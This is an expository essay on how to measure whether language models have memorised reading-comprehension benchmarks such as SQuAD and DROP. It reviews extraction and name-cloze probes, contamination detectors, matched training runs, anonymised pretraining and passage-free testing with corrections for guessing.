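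An average can hide this variation. Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate was only about 0.6 per cent across random sequences from the collection that contains these books. A benchmark with a low average could likewise include a few passages that a model has memorised completely. A probe may also miss memorised text if its prompt is too short. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens, the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

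Models seem to rarely recall ordinary Wikipedia text verbatim. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) took excerpts of about 500 characters from the December 2020 and April 2025 versions of some 200 articles. They gave six models the article's title and the start of each excerpt, and counted an attempt as successful if at least 20 of the remaining tokens (about 37 on average) matched in order. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 1.4 per cent of the older excerpts and 1.9 per cent of the newer ones. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with 6.1 and 2.8 per cent.

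This is weak evidence that models have forgotten what the articles say, because factual memorisation doesn't require the verbatim kind. A chatbot may also reply to an excerpt in its own words instead of continuing it. (Cooper and colleagues tested only models that continue text, for this reason.)

### Filling in a name

A name-cloze probe requires much less of the model, which only has to supply a name deleted from a passage. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, ran this test on excerpts from 20 English novels. One excerpt was a line of speech about how somebody would put things right if he were at home, with the name Tom deleted. GPT-4o supplied the right name in 38.6 per cent of the English excerpts. The models' accuracy was close to zero on novels from 2024, which they had probably not trained on. Such a line contains almost no clues to the name, so a right answer is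 decent evidence that the model remembers the book.

The team also tested translations. GPT-4o's accuracy was 19.7 per cent on published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. It was 6.3 per cent on new machine translations into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which the team could find no published version of the books. The model could not have memorised the wording of those translations, so it must have connected them with what it had learned in another language. A model may therefore still recognise a benchmark passage after an experimenter rewords it.

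The same probe fails to distinguish older Wikipedia excerpts from newer ones. Janicki and colleagues found that GPT-4o supplied 80.3 per cent of the missing names in both the 2020 and the 2025 excerpts. The AUC was close to 50 per cent for all six models. One explanation is that the two versions of an article share so much text that the models had in effect already seen the newer one.

The team's second test avoids this problem because it compared scientific papers from 2020 with papers from late 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o supplied the right name in 61.2 per cent of the older papers and 50.0 per cent of the newer ones, so it could work out half of the names in papers that appeared after its training. Factual prose contains clues that a line of dialogue lacks. Anyone who knows some military history can complete "Montgomery's victory at El ____ in 1942" without having read that sentence.

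The probe is therefore a poor test of whether a particular Wikipedia passage was in the training data. It is more informative about answer recall. Many SQuAD answers are names, and GPT-4o restored four fifths of the names missing from these excerpts, even though the prompt didn't contain them. It inferred some of them from the surrounding text, and the experiment can't separate inference from recall.

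### Letting the model run on

A more direct test of question-and-answer contamination is to see whether a model writes out benchmark items that are not in its prompt. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with four base models, which developers release before training them to follow instructions. Researchers usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples and a new question, and the software stops the model once it has answered. Qin's team removed this stopping rule. A base model then tends to continue the pattern by writing another question and answer, which the team compared with the rest of the test set.

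The clearest case was Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on OpenBookQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions about elementary science. In one run, the model answered the question it was given and then reproduced the next 15, 14 of them exactly, in the order of the test file, which a model could not work out from knowledge of science.

The team counted an item only if the model reproduced the whole question, all the answer options or the whole passage, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. By this rule, ERNIE reproduced 85.4 per cent of OpenBookQA, and the other three models reproduced none. For TriviaQA, which the team ran without documents, the rate was 0.3 per cent or less in every model. For DROP, the only one of the 20 benchmarks to pair every question with a Wikipedia passage, the rate was between 1.9 and 3.3 per cent.

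The team also recalculated each score with the reproduced items marked wrong. The table gives the F1 scores for DROP and the share of items that met looser versions of the rule.

| Base model | Question reproduced | Question and passage | Question, passage and answer | Original score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.5% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 70.06 | 68.65 |
| Hy3-preview | 8.8% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 68.41 | 67.28 |
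| MiMo-V2.5 | 10.9% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 68.88 | 67.62 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 7.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 68.74 | 67.31 |

A strict rule normally gives a lower bound on contamination, because a model that has memorised an item gets no match if it changes one word or happens to write something else. This can greatly affect the results. ERNIE reproduced 96.3 per cent of the programming benchmark HumanEval but only 6.1 per cent of HumanEval+, which contains the same problems. It wrote out nearly all the problem descriptions in both cases, but the reference solutions can differ, and the rule requires an exact match. Matching on DROP was also harder because the team limited each output to 256 tokens, which one passage can nearly fill. The limit for OpenBookQA was 1,024 tokens.

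But the DROP figures may also be too high. DROP has several questions for each passage, and the first two solved examples in the team's prompt use the same report of an American football game. A model that follows this pattern may copy the passage it has just used and add another question. Questions about football reports are formulaic ("Who scored the first touchdown of the game?"), so some of the model's questions will match a test question by chance. The model can then find the answer by reading the copied passage, and the result would count as a leak.

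Qin and colleagues discount their results on the WinoGrande benchmark for a similar reason. Its sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model given one in its prompt can write the other, and all four models reproduced between 12.6 and 14.4 per cent of the items. The rates on DROP are also similar across models, and ERNIE has the lowest, although it reproduced far more of several other benchmarks than the other models did. I would expect a different pattern if the matches came mainly from leaked copies of DROP.

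### Reciting an item and needing it

Marking every reproduced item wrong assumes that the model could not have answered it otherwise. On OpenBookQA, this cuts ERNIE's score from 98.60 to 14.20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. DeepSeek's model scored 95.80 per cent without reproducing any items. The questions are evidently easy for current models, and ERNIE could probably have answered most of them without the leak.

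Going by the published percentages, ERNIE reproduced 427 of the 500 items and answered 422 of those correctly (98.8 per cent). Of the 73 it did not reproduce, it answered 71 correctly (97.3 per cent). Some of the 73 may also have been in its training data, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the leak, but it gives no sign that ERNIE's high score depends on the items it can recite.

The same arithmetic gives a more surprising result for DROP. DeepSeek's model loses 1.41 points when 3.3 per cent of the items get no credit, so its average F1 on those items was 1.41/0.033, or about 43, compared with 70 on the whole benchmark. The corresponding figures are about 54 for Hy3 and 42 for MiMo, also far below their overall scores, and about 75 for ERNIE. If the count includes every item whose question the model reproduced, all four averages fall between 51 and 55. Models that had memorised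 these items and used what they remembered should have done better on them than on the rest. Either many of the matches are accidental, or the models didn't use what they had memorised. The items may also be harder than average, which could hide some benefit.

The recalculated scores still put an upper limit on the effect of memorisation. Even if every point on the reproduced items came from memory, this would explain less than 1.5 points of any model's DROP score. The limit does not cover facts learned from other texts, or passages that a model has memorised without their questions.

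### How reliable the detectors are

Further training can hide the evidence that a benchmark has leaked into a model's training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned models on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, then tested how well ten detectors could distinguish those questions from the other half. Several did so fairly well at first. In one model, the detector based on loss had an AUC of about 75 per cent. The team then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, using only questions from outside the benchmarks. The AUC fell to about 61 per cent, and with more of this training it approached 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

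After reinforcement learning, the detectors failed to identify the leak, but the contaminated model still scored about 5 points higher on average than a model that had gone through the same stages without the leaked questions. The detectors failed because most of them rely on a difference in confidence between the leaked and unseen halves of each benchmark, and the model had become nearly as confident about the unseen half. The team also took models that already reasoned well and, as the last training step, fine-tuned them on leaked questions with worked solutions. Almost all the detectors did little better than chance on these models.

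None of these benchmarks tests reading comprehension, but most current chatbots go through reinforcement learning of some kind. A clean result from a perplexity test on such a model is therefore weak evidence that its training data were uncontaminated.

Zawalski and colleagues propose a different kind of detector, Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC. It compares the model with itself. First it measures the average log-probability of the tokens in an item. It then puts another item from the same dataset in front and measures the first item again. If the dataset is new to the model, the added item usually helps, because it shows the model what the format, vocabulary and subject are like. If the model trained on the dataset, it has little left to learn from an example, and the extra text may disrupt its recall of the exact words. The CoDeC score is the share of items on which confidence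 falls:

S = (1/N) × (number of items with Δ < 0)

Here Δ is the log-probability with the added item minus the log-probability without it, and N is the number of items. If confidence falls on 850 of 1,000 items, the score is 85 per cent. Comparing the two log-probabilities removes much of the problem with easy text, because an easy item is easy in both measurements.

CoDeC had an AUC of 99.9 per cent on the same 13 models, compared with 75.7 per cent for loss. Nearly all the training datasets scored above 80 per cent and nearly all the unseen ones below 60. This is a strong result, but classifying whole datasets is easier than picking out leaked questions from a single benchmark, as Wang's team tried to do. Wang's team did not test CoDeC. Zawalski and colleagues checked that it detects ordinary fine-tuning on a benchmark, but this leaves open how well it would work if a long period of reinforcement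 learning followed the leak. It fails on one heavily post-trained model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99 per cent on every dataset because it tended to end the text and start a conversation.

A high CoDeC score also doesn't prove that the benchmark was in the training data. When the team fine-tuned a model on some questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark, it got high CoDeC scores on other MMLU questions it had not been trained on. Paraphrases had a similar effect. This is a serious limitation for SQuAD, because a model trained on Wikipedia has learned what its paragraphs are like and might score high even if SQuAD's articles were missing from its training data. Running CoDeC on the questions alone would be a better test of question-and-answer contamination.

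None of these detectors measures how many points contamination adds to a score. To measure that, researchers need to train two copies of a model on data that differs only in whether it includes the benchmark text.

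## Training models with and without the contaminating text

Searches and probes can suggest that a benchmark item was in a model's training data, but they cannot show whether the leak raised the model's score, because leaked items may be easier than the rest. To test this, researchers train two copies of a model on the same data, except that one copy's data also includes the benchmark material, and give both copies the same test. Since both copies answer the same items, differences in item difficulty cannot explain a gap between their scores.

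Training on leaked benchmark items can raise a model's score in two ways. The model may remember some of the answers, but it also gets practice at reading a passage and giving a short answer in the format the benchmark expects. Researchers can separate these effects by training one copy of the model without the leaked items, a second with them, and a third with the same number of similar items that are not in the test. If the copies score 80, 84 and 83, practice explains 3 of the 4 points gained from the leaked items, and memory of the test items explains at most 1.

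Few teams can afford to train a large model several times. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) estimate that their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days of computing, from the start of training to evaluation, at a cost of $2.75 million. Most experiments therefore use small models or change only the last part of training.

### Olmo 3's matched runs

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data as well as its models. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the models went through "midtraining", a stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text with a high share of mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger and her colleagues focused on this stage for decontamination, the removal of benchmark material before training, because earlier experiments suggested that models memorise most strongly near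 the end of training.

Their tool, decon, uses n-gram matching in two phases. The detection phase samples n-grams at regular intervals in each training document and checks whether any appear in a benchmark. When one does, the cluster expansion phase examines the text on both sides and counts how many neighbouring n-grams also match. If the result is above a threshold, the team deletes the document. The quick first phase leaves only a few documents to examine closely.

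With n set to 5, the 11-word question "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?" gives seven strings. A history page with the sentence "Rommel lost the Battle of El Alamein in November 1942" contains one of them ("the battle of el alamein"), which is enough for a hit in the detection phase. But the strings on either side don't match, so the page stays in the data. On a quiz page with the whole question, all seven strings match. Short questions are still a weak point. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a later family of open models, reports that its developers raised the question n-gram length from the tool's default of 5 tokens to 8 so that a match would need a longer overlap.

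The first version of decon failed on two of the main reading-comprehension benchmarks. It missed SQuAD 2.0 because of a preprocessing fault and mishandled DROP, where a short question follows a long passage. The team corrected this by scoring the question, answer and passage separately. A match now depends mainly on the question, with the answer or passage as supporting evidence when the question is short or has been edited. An ordinary copy of a Wikipedia article contains a passage but no benchmark question, so the tool presumably leaves it in place. The experiment therefore mostly tests question-and-answer contamination.

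Ettinger and colleagues compared midtraining on the final, decontaminated data with a matched run of 100 billion tokens on the same sources before decontamination. Much of the contamination was in existing collections of training tasks, such as Flan, which uses templates to turn benchmark items into prompts. Many of the matches were exact copies of benchmark questions and answers with template text in between, and some sources contained a complete validation or test set.

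Removing the contamination substantially changed scores on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. On an easier version of SQuAD, in which the model chose from several answers instead of writing its own, scores were at their ceiling in both runs. Equal scores near the ceiling do not show that contamination is harmless, because a model that can already answer nearly every item has little to gain from it.

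The whole test set of GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, had leaked, but the model did better on it after decontamination. The developers of Marin 32B, another open model, had found the same thing and thought the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. Chance may also play a part. The Olmo team midtrained its 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same data with different random seeds, and the two runs scored about 3 points apart on GSM Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K. A small gap between a contaminated run and a clean one could easily have the same cause.

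### What the DROP result leaves open

Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in scores on DROP and SQuAD may reflect less memorisation, less practice on similar items, or both, because the team removed practice material along with the leaked test items. It deleted matches with every portion of every benchmark, including the portions published for training, because it sometimes tests on those portions to get a larger sample. For DROP, this meant removing over 60,000 training examples, more than six times the 9,536 items that developers usually test on.

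The same project provides evidence that practice matters. The team had a language model write new questions about Wikipedia passages, under rules modelled on the instructions that benchmark makers give to crowdworkers. In a trial run, a model trained on 10 billion tokens, 4.2 billion of them from this collection, scored nearly 2 points higher on a group of question-answering benchmarks than a model trained on web text alone. The improvement was concentrated on DROP, SQuAD and CoQA. This result doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia. Some of the new questions may have been about the same paragraphs and similar to SQuAD's own questions.

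In other respects, the matched runs may understate contamination. Both started from the same pretrained model, so anything it had already learned about the benchmarks was present in both. The decontaminated data may also have included reworded items. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its version of the tool will not find paraphrases or translations, and Spiesberger and colleagues found reworded copies of programming problems in Olmo 3's training data despite the filtering. The runs therefore measure the effect of removing detectable copies from the last part of base training, but they don't provide a comparison with a model that never saw the benchmarks.

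### Separating practice from memory

An older experiment, in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024), includes the missing third copy, a control model. It used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, and divided SQuAD into three equal parts, one for fine-tuning, one for testing and an "in-domain" part for the control. The baseline model was fine-tuned on the first part only. A contaminated model was trained on the test items and 10,000 pages of ordinary web text before the same fine-tuning. The control model was trained in the same way as the contaminated one, but with the in-domain items instead of the test items.

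The team tried six ways of presenting the leaked items and prepared the control items the same way each time. It repeated the experiment on the Children's Book Test (CBT), in which a model must supply a word missing from a sentence in a children's story. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over three runs. The baseline scored 41.8 on SQuAD and 19.4 on CBT.

| Form of the added items | SQuAD, test items added | SQuAD, control items added | CBT, test items added | CBT, control items added |
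|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.4 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Scattered among web text | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 42.9 |
| Answers rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 49.0 |
| Extra text in the passage | 53.6 | 52.9 | 49.1 | 50.5 |
| Changed question format | 48.1 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Passage removed | 38.8 | 44.6 | 46.5 | 40.8 |

Training on unchanged SQuAD test items raised the score by 11.6 points, and training on other SQuAD items raised it by 10.7, so memory of the test items could explain only 0.9 points of the gain. The standard deviation across the three runs was about 0.9 in each condition, so this difference could be chance. Even a model fine-tuned directly on the test items reached only 55.7. On CBT, memory seems to have contributed more. The score rose by 32.7 points, compared with 24.8 in the control, a difference of 7.9.

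Without the control, a researcher could have wrongly attributed nearly all of the improvement on SQuAD to leaked answers. The DROP result for Olmo 3 could be misread in the same way, although a modern model already trained on many kinds of questions should need less practice than GPT-2 did.

Two rows of the table are hard to explain because training on the test items led to lower scores than training on the control items. When the added items had no passages, the model that had seen the SQuAD test questions and answers scored 5.9 points lower than the one that had seen other questions. Palavalli and colleagues suggest that items without passages do badly because they look too different from the test, but the control items had the same format. Perhaps the model had learned to answer the test questions from a poor memory of the answers instead of using the passage, or perhaps results vary more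 between data samples than the three runs indicate. Scores were also lower than the control's in the row with a changed format, where the SQuAD questions came with multiple-choice options. If differences of 3 to 6 points can go against expectation, a 1-point difference in the expected direction deserves little weight.

Palavalli and colleagues put more weight on the positive differences and conclude that exposure to test data helps in question answering. They point out that rewritten answers are a particular problem because ordinary decontamination would not catch them. The SQuAD model trained on GPT-3.5's answers scored 2.1 points above its control, although only about three quarters of those answers matched the reference exactly.

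*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments that trained models of different sizes on varying numbers of copies of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, as measured by loss on the test. GPT-2 Large is far smaller than a frontier model, so its small gain from memory on SQuAD is a poor guide to what one would gain from the same leak.

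### Learning from the passage alone

None of the six versions contains the passage without its question and answer, although this is the most common kind of contamination for benchmarks built on Wikipedia. Palavalli and colleagues call training on test inputs without their labels "transductive learning" and do not count it as contamination, though they expect it to raise scores by making the model familiar with the kind of text in the test. They note that other researchers, including Jiang and colleagues in 2024, do count inputs alone as contamination in classification tasks.

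For some tasks, the inputs are clearly distinct from the answers. A model can train on a film review without learning that the benchmark labels it "positive". The distinction is less clear in SQuAD, where the input already contains the answer. The experiment worth running is to train a model on documents and then test it on questions about them that it has never seen.

FictionalQA comes close to this. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events, with made-up people and places, and write an outline of each. From each outline it wrote documents in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and then questions about the documents. To exclude questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o got wrong without the document for their multiple-choice tests. They then further trained several Llama and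 Gemma base models on a mixture of 5 per cent invented documents and 95 per cent ordinary web text, without any of the questions.

After this training, the models did better on multiple-choice questions about the invented events, and larger models improved more. Further training on the web text alone produced no such improvement. Since the prompt contained no document, the gain had to come from what the models had stored in their parameters. This counts against the argument OpenAI's researchers made for GPT-3, that exposure to a passage gives a model only background information, because a model can learn an answer from a document without training on the question.

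The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from knowledge of particular facts. In one version, the training documents covered only two thirds of the events, yet accuracy on questions about the remaining third rose by only slightly less. The models could not have recalled facts about those events, because no training document described them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute the improvement to some combination of facts and general patterns, which they could not cleanly separate. They also suspect that their documents overlapped more across events than they had intended. If GPT-4o tends to choose similar names and plots each time, a model trained on many of its stories could use those cues to guess the most likely answer about a new one, without recalling it.

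The form of the training text also mattered. Models trained on the outlines, which list the people, places and facts of each event in a plain structure, improved least on the questions, even though they had almost completely memorised the outlines. Models trained on the more varied documents improved more. The facts in a SQuAD passage about a famous subject also appear in varied documents, since news stories, school notes and travel pages on the web repeat them in different words.

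In FictionalQA, the models answered questions without the documents, so it does not test reading comprehension in the usual sense. It shows that training on a text can help a model answer questions about it when the text is absent, but not whether that training also helps when the text is in the prompt.

### How much a model forgets

A model may see a leaked item once and then train on billions of other tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, measured how much of the benefit of seeing it remains. To save money, they ran ten experiments in one training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing 1.8 per cent of its 210 billion training tokens. They tested for interference between the experiments and found it negligible.

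One of the ten repeated an earlier experiment on forgetting. The researchers inserted benchmark questions with their correct options into the training data, some of them 4 times and others up to 144 times, spread evenly over the run. At the end of training, the advantage was about 1 percentage point for questions inserted 4 times and still 19 points for those inserted 144 times. Forgetting therefore occurs, but it doesn't remove the effect of heavy repetition.

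The original experiment found somewhat larger effects with a similar amount of training relative to the model's size. Bordt and Pawelczyk used 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the ratio that DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study recommended in 2022 as the best use of a given computing budget. Developers now often use much higher ratios. The smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, or more than 800 per parameter. If a few copies of a question appear early in such a model's pretraining, the large amount of text that follows can weaken their effect.

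The timing of contamination matters as well as the number of copies. In the same training run, the probability that the model assigned to a batch of text jumped immediately after it trained on that batch, and much of the gain then faded. Another of the ten experiments added a faint numerical watermark to some of the training text, and the watermark was easier to detect in text that the model had seen late. Both results support the Olmo team's decision to concentrate on midtraining. Palavalli and colleagues acknowledge that their model saw the leaked items late, with only fine-tuning still to come. If they had put those items at the start of pretraining, the small advantage on SQuAD would probably have been even smaller.

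These results apply to whole benchmark questions with their answers. Forgetting weakens recall of those items much more than recall of the facts in a reading-comprehension passage, because the facts recur throughout training, including near the end. The exact wording of a quiz question about El Alamein may appear on only a few pages, but every history of the desert war gives the location of the battle.

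It is also difficult to keep a passage out of a training run entirely. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an experiment on texts that did not appear verbatim in their model's training data, and the model still completed 74.4 per cent of the sequences word for word. A model can evidently assemble a text from near copies or fragments, so deleting every exact copy of a Wikipedia paragraph may not remove what the model can learn from it.

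### Pretraining with the names removed

Rather than searching for benchmark passages, an experimenter can keep all the training documents but remove the names that link facts to real people, places, organisations and events. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used a program to replace these names with numbered placeholders such as "PERSON184". Each name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so the model could follow who did what in a text without learning anything lasting about a real person. The program left numbers and dates unchanged, and the team estimated that it missed 10 to 13 per cent of the names.

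The team trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text, one with the names and one without. The smallest collection had 2.5 billion tokens, nearly 90 per cent of them from Wikipedia and the rest from news articles. Larger collections of 10 and 20 billion tokens also included books and general web pages. The team then fine-tuned each model on the training portion of each benchmark. The table gives accuracy on SQuAD for the models with at least a billion parameters.

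| Model and training tokens | No passage, names kept | No passage, names removed | With passage, names kept | With passage, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 1.7B, 2.5 billion | 33.4 | 1.8 | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| SmolLM 1.7B, 10 billion | 24.7 | 1.1 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| SmolLM 1.7B, 20 billion | 27.5 | 1.9 | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 1B, 2.5 billion | 33.1 | 1.7 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3B, 2.5 billion | 39.7 | 1.9 | 50.5 | 53.9 |

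In the first row, accuracy without the passage falls from 33.4 to 1.8 per cent when the names are gone, but accuracy with the passage rises from 55.9 to 59.8. The other rows show the same pattern. If these models had needed to recall facts about named people and places to do well on SQuAD, the scores with the passage should have fallen too.

The results also show that subtracting passage-free accuracy from the ordinary score can underestimate how many questions a model can answer by reading. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model with names, the subtraction gives 50.5 − 39.7 = 10.8 points for reading. The matching model with placeholders, which could recall almost nothing, scored 53.9. Unless the placeholders made the test much easier, a model of this kind can answer far more than 10.8 per cent of the questions by reading.

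But the placeholders did change the test, because Cohen and colleagues anonymised the benchmark as well as the training data. The El Alamein sentence would become something like "The 1942 EVENT12 in PLACE7", and the question would ask in which country EVENT12 took place. The model would answer "PLACE7", and a program would change this back to "Egypt". The anonymised test is easier than the original in at least two ways. Each placeholder shows what type of thing it stands for, which makes the answer easier to guess from cues. The model also has to copy only one token, where the original name might have had several. These differences may account for some or all of the 3.9-point improvement.

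The procedure also helps to explain why accuracy collapsed without the passage. Nobody could answer the question about EVENT12 from the question alone, however much they knew about the war. The prompt also contains no placeholder for Egypt that the program could change back into the right name. Questions whose answers are names were therefore almost certain to score near zero. This result confirms that the model with placeholders couldn't use recall on such questions, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge the training had kept out of the model's parameters.

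Oddly, replacing names with placeholders also helped on benchmarks where names hardly matter. On PIQA, whose questions are about everyday physical tasks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70.5 to 76.2 per cent. Avoiding misleading memories of famous people can explain little of that gain. Cohen and colleagues also tried other ways of disturbing the training text, such as masking random tokens or shuffling the names, but these gave only marginal improvements. The benefit therefore does seem to be specific to placeholders, but part of it may be that text with placeholders teaches a small model about language more efficiently. In that case, some of the rise on SQuAD has nothing to do with a change in how the model balances memory against the passage.

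Even a perfectly fair test would show that a model can reach a given score without recalling names, but not how its twin with names reached its own score. That twin may have used recall wherever it could and relied on the passage only when recall failed. The fine-tuning makes this harder to judge because it used the benchmark's own training items, which would teach each model to look for the answer in the passage. People usually give a chatbot a passage and a question without first fine-tuning it on similar items.

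The small scale of these experiments is a further reason for caution. The largest training collection, at 20 billion tokens, is about one three-hundredth the size of Olmo 3's. None of these models read SQuAD passages well, with or without names, and they must have known little about the world compared with a current model. A larger model can recall more but also reads better, and the table doesn't show which ability grows faster. Training a second version of a frontier model on anonymised text would be very expensive, whereas removing the passage from the existing model's prompt costs almost nothing.

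## Asking the questions without the passage

In a passage-free test, researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it. A right answer without the passage must come from recall or guessing, but it doesn't show how the model got the answer when it had the passage.

### Question-only models in 2018

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Kaushik and Lipton applied the idea to five benchmarks of the time by training models on altered copies of each. In the question-only copies, random words replaced the passage, with the possible answers scattered among them. The passage-only copies paired each passage with a randomly chosen question. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest, where the task is to supply a missing word or name.

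| Benchmark | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN (news articles) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (news articles) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

Models did poorly on SQuAD without the passage, but on the missing-verb questions in the Children's Book Test, a model did better with the question alone than with the 20 sentences of story before it. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that the makers of every new benchmark publish question-only baselines.

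These systems were not pretrained language models and learned mainly from each benchmark's own training items, so a high question-only score was evidence of cues in the benchmark. A current model can also answer from parametric memory, and SQuAD now looks more vulnerable to question-only answering. When Cohen and colleagues kept the names in the training text, accuracy on SQuAD without the passage rose with model size, from 11.2 per cent at 135 million parameters to 18.6 at 360 million and 33.4 at 1.7 billion. Most of that increase is probably due to recall, because SQuAD has no answer options to choose from, though larger models may also be slightly better at guessing.

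### A two-by-two table

Suppose a model answers 100 items with and without their passages, and a researcher sorts the results:

| | Right without the passage | Wrong without the passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the passage | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Wrong with the passage | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model needed the passage for 35 of its 80 right answers. It had another way to get the other 45, and the table doesn't show whether it used that or read the passage. Reading could therefore account for anywhere from 35 to all 80 right answers, and recall and guessing together for at most 45.

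Subtracting the score without the passage from the score with it gives 80 − 50 = 30, which is below the lowest of these figures for reading. It also deducts the 5 items on which the model did worse with the passage, although those mistakes don't cancel its successes on other items.

Many papers publish only the total scores with and without the passage. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right with the passage and 50 without it, it got between 30 (80 + 50 − 100) and 50 items right both times, so it needed the passage for between 30 and 50 items. Publishing the result for each item would remove this uncertainty without further testing.

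Fu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Context*, gives enough detail to fill in a table with actual results. A small model answered 234 four-option questions about detective novels, first from the question and options alone and then with excerpts from the book. It got 94 right without the excerpts and 126 with the best method of choosing them, including 60 of the 140 it had missed at first. So it got 66 right both times, 60 only with the excerpts, 28 only without them and 80 neither time. Subtracting the first score from the second gives 32 questions, about half the 60 that the model got right only with the excerpts.

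The 28 lost answers suggest that many of the original 94 were lucky guesses. Luck can also inflate the 60. If the excerpts had been useless and the model had guessed again on the 140 questions, it would have got about 35 right. So when there are options to guess from, the number of items that "needed the passage" is not a strict minimum for how many the model answered by reading. Memory can also inflate that number, because a passage, like the longer prompts from *Beloved*, may help a model recall something that the question alone did not.

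### Correcting for chance

Psychometricians have a simple correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. It assumes that the test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, succeeding at the chance rate c. Accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k) × c

and solving for k gives

k = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) asked the same questions with four answer options and with none, which makes *NovelQA* a good test case. Their benchmark has 2,305 questions about 89 English novels, many of them classics. Without the book, GPT-4 chose the right option 60.94 per cent of the time. With c = 0.25, the correction gives k = (0.6094 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 47.9 per cent. When GPT-4 had to write the answer itself, it scored 34.30 per cent.

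| Model, without the book | Four options | Four options, corrected for chance | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.94 | 47.9 | 34.30 |
| Claude 2.1 | 51.77 | 35.7 | 22.36 |
| InternLM2-Chat-20b | 33.05 | 10.7 | 15.51 |
| InternLM2-Chat-7b | 33.58 | 11.4 | 14.12 |

For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the corrected figure is still about 13 points above the score for written answers, probably because the formula allows only for complete knowledge or blind guessing, whereas a test-taker can often rule out an option or two. If GPT-4 knew only the 34.3 per cent of answers it could write down, it must have chosen correctly on about 41 per cent of the remaining questions, roughly the rate expected from guessing among two or three options instead of four. Some of the difference may be real knowledge, since people also recognise names they can't produce unaided. The grading of written answers was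 also strict, and a rough number counted as wrong if the question asked for an exact one.

The two InternLM models show the opposite pattern, with corrected figures below their written scores. They may have handled the multiple-choice format badly, since the team asked all the questions about a book in one prompt. The corrected figure is therefore a rough guide to what a model knows, and it can be too high or too low.

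With the book in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 71.80 per cent on the multiple-choice version and 46.88 per cent on written answers. Without the book, it kept 85 per cent of its multiple-choice score and 73 per cent of its written score. These shares exaggerate the importance of memory, because the novels average over 200,000 tokens and the team cut off the ends of the longer ones to fit GPT-4's limit of 128,000. Even so, GPT-4 could answer a third of the questions in writing without the book, so it had clearly memorised a good deal about these novels.

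### Answering from the options alone

Researchers can also remove the question as well as the passage. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open-weight models only the answer options from three benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter.

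The team then tested whether the models had memorised the items. It gave them each question with four blank options, four copies of the correct answer or no options, and asked for the letter of the correct option. Only a model that had seen the item with its options in the same order could do this, and the models hardly ever beat the baseline. This is evidence that they did not recall the items verbatim, but they may still have recalled the facts. Options-only accuracy was highest on HellaSwag, the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. NovelQA has the same design, with wrong options written by GPT-4, so differences in style between right and wrong options may have helped models there too.

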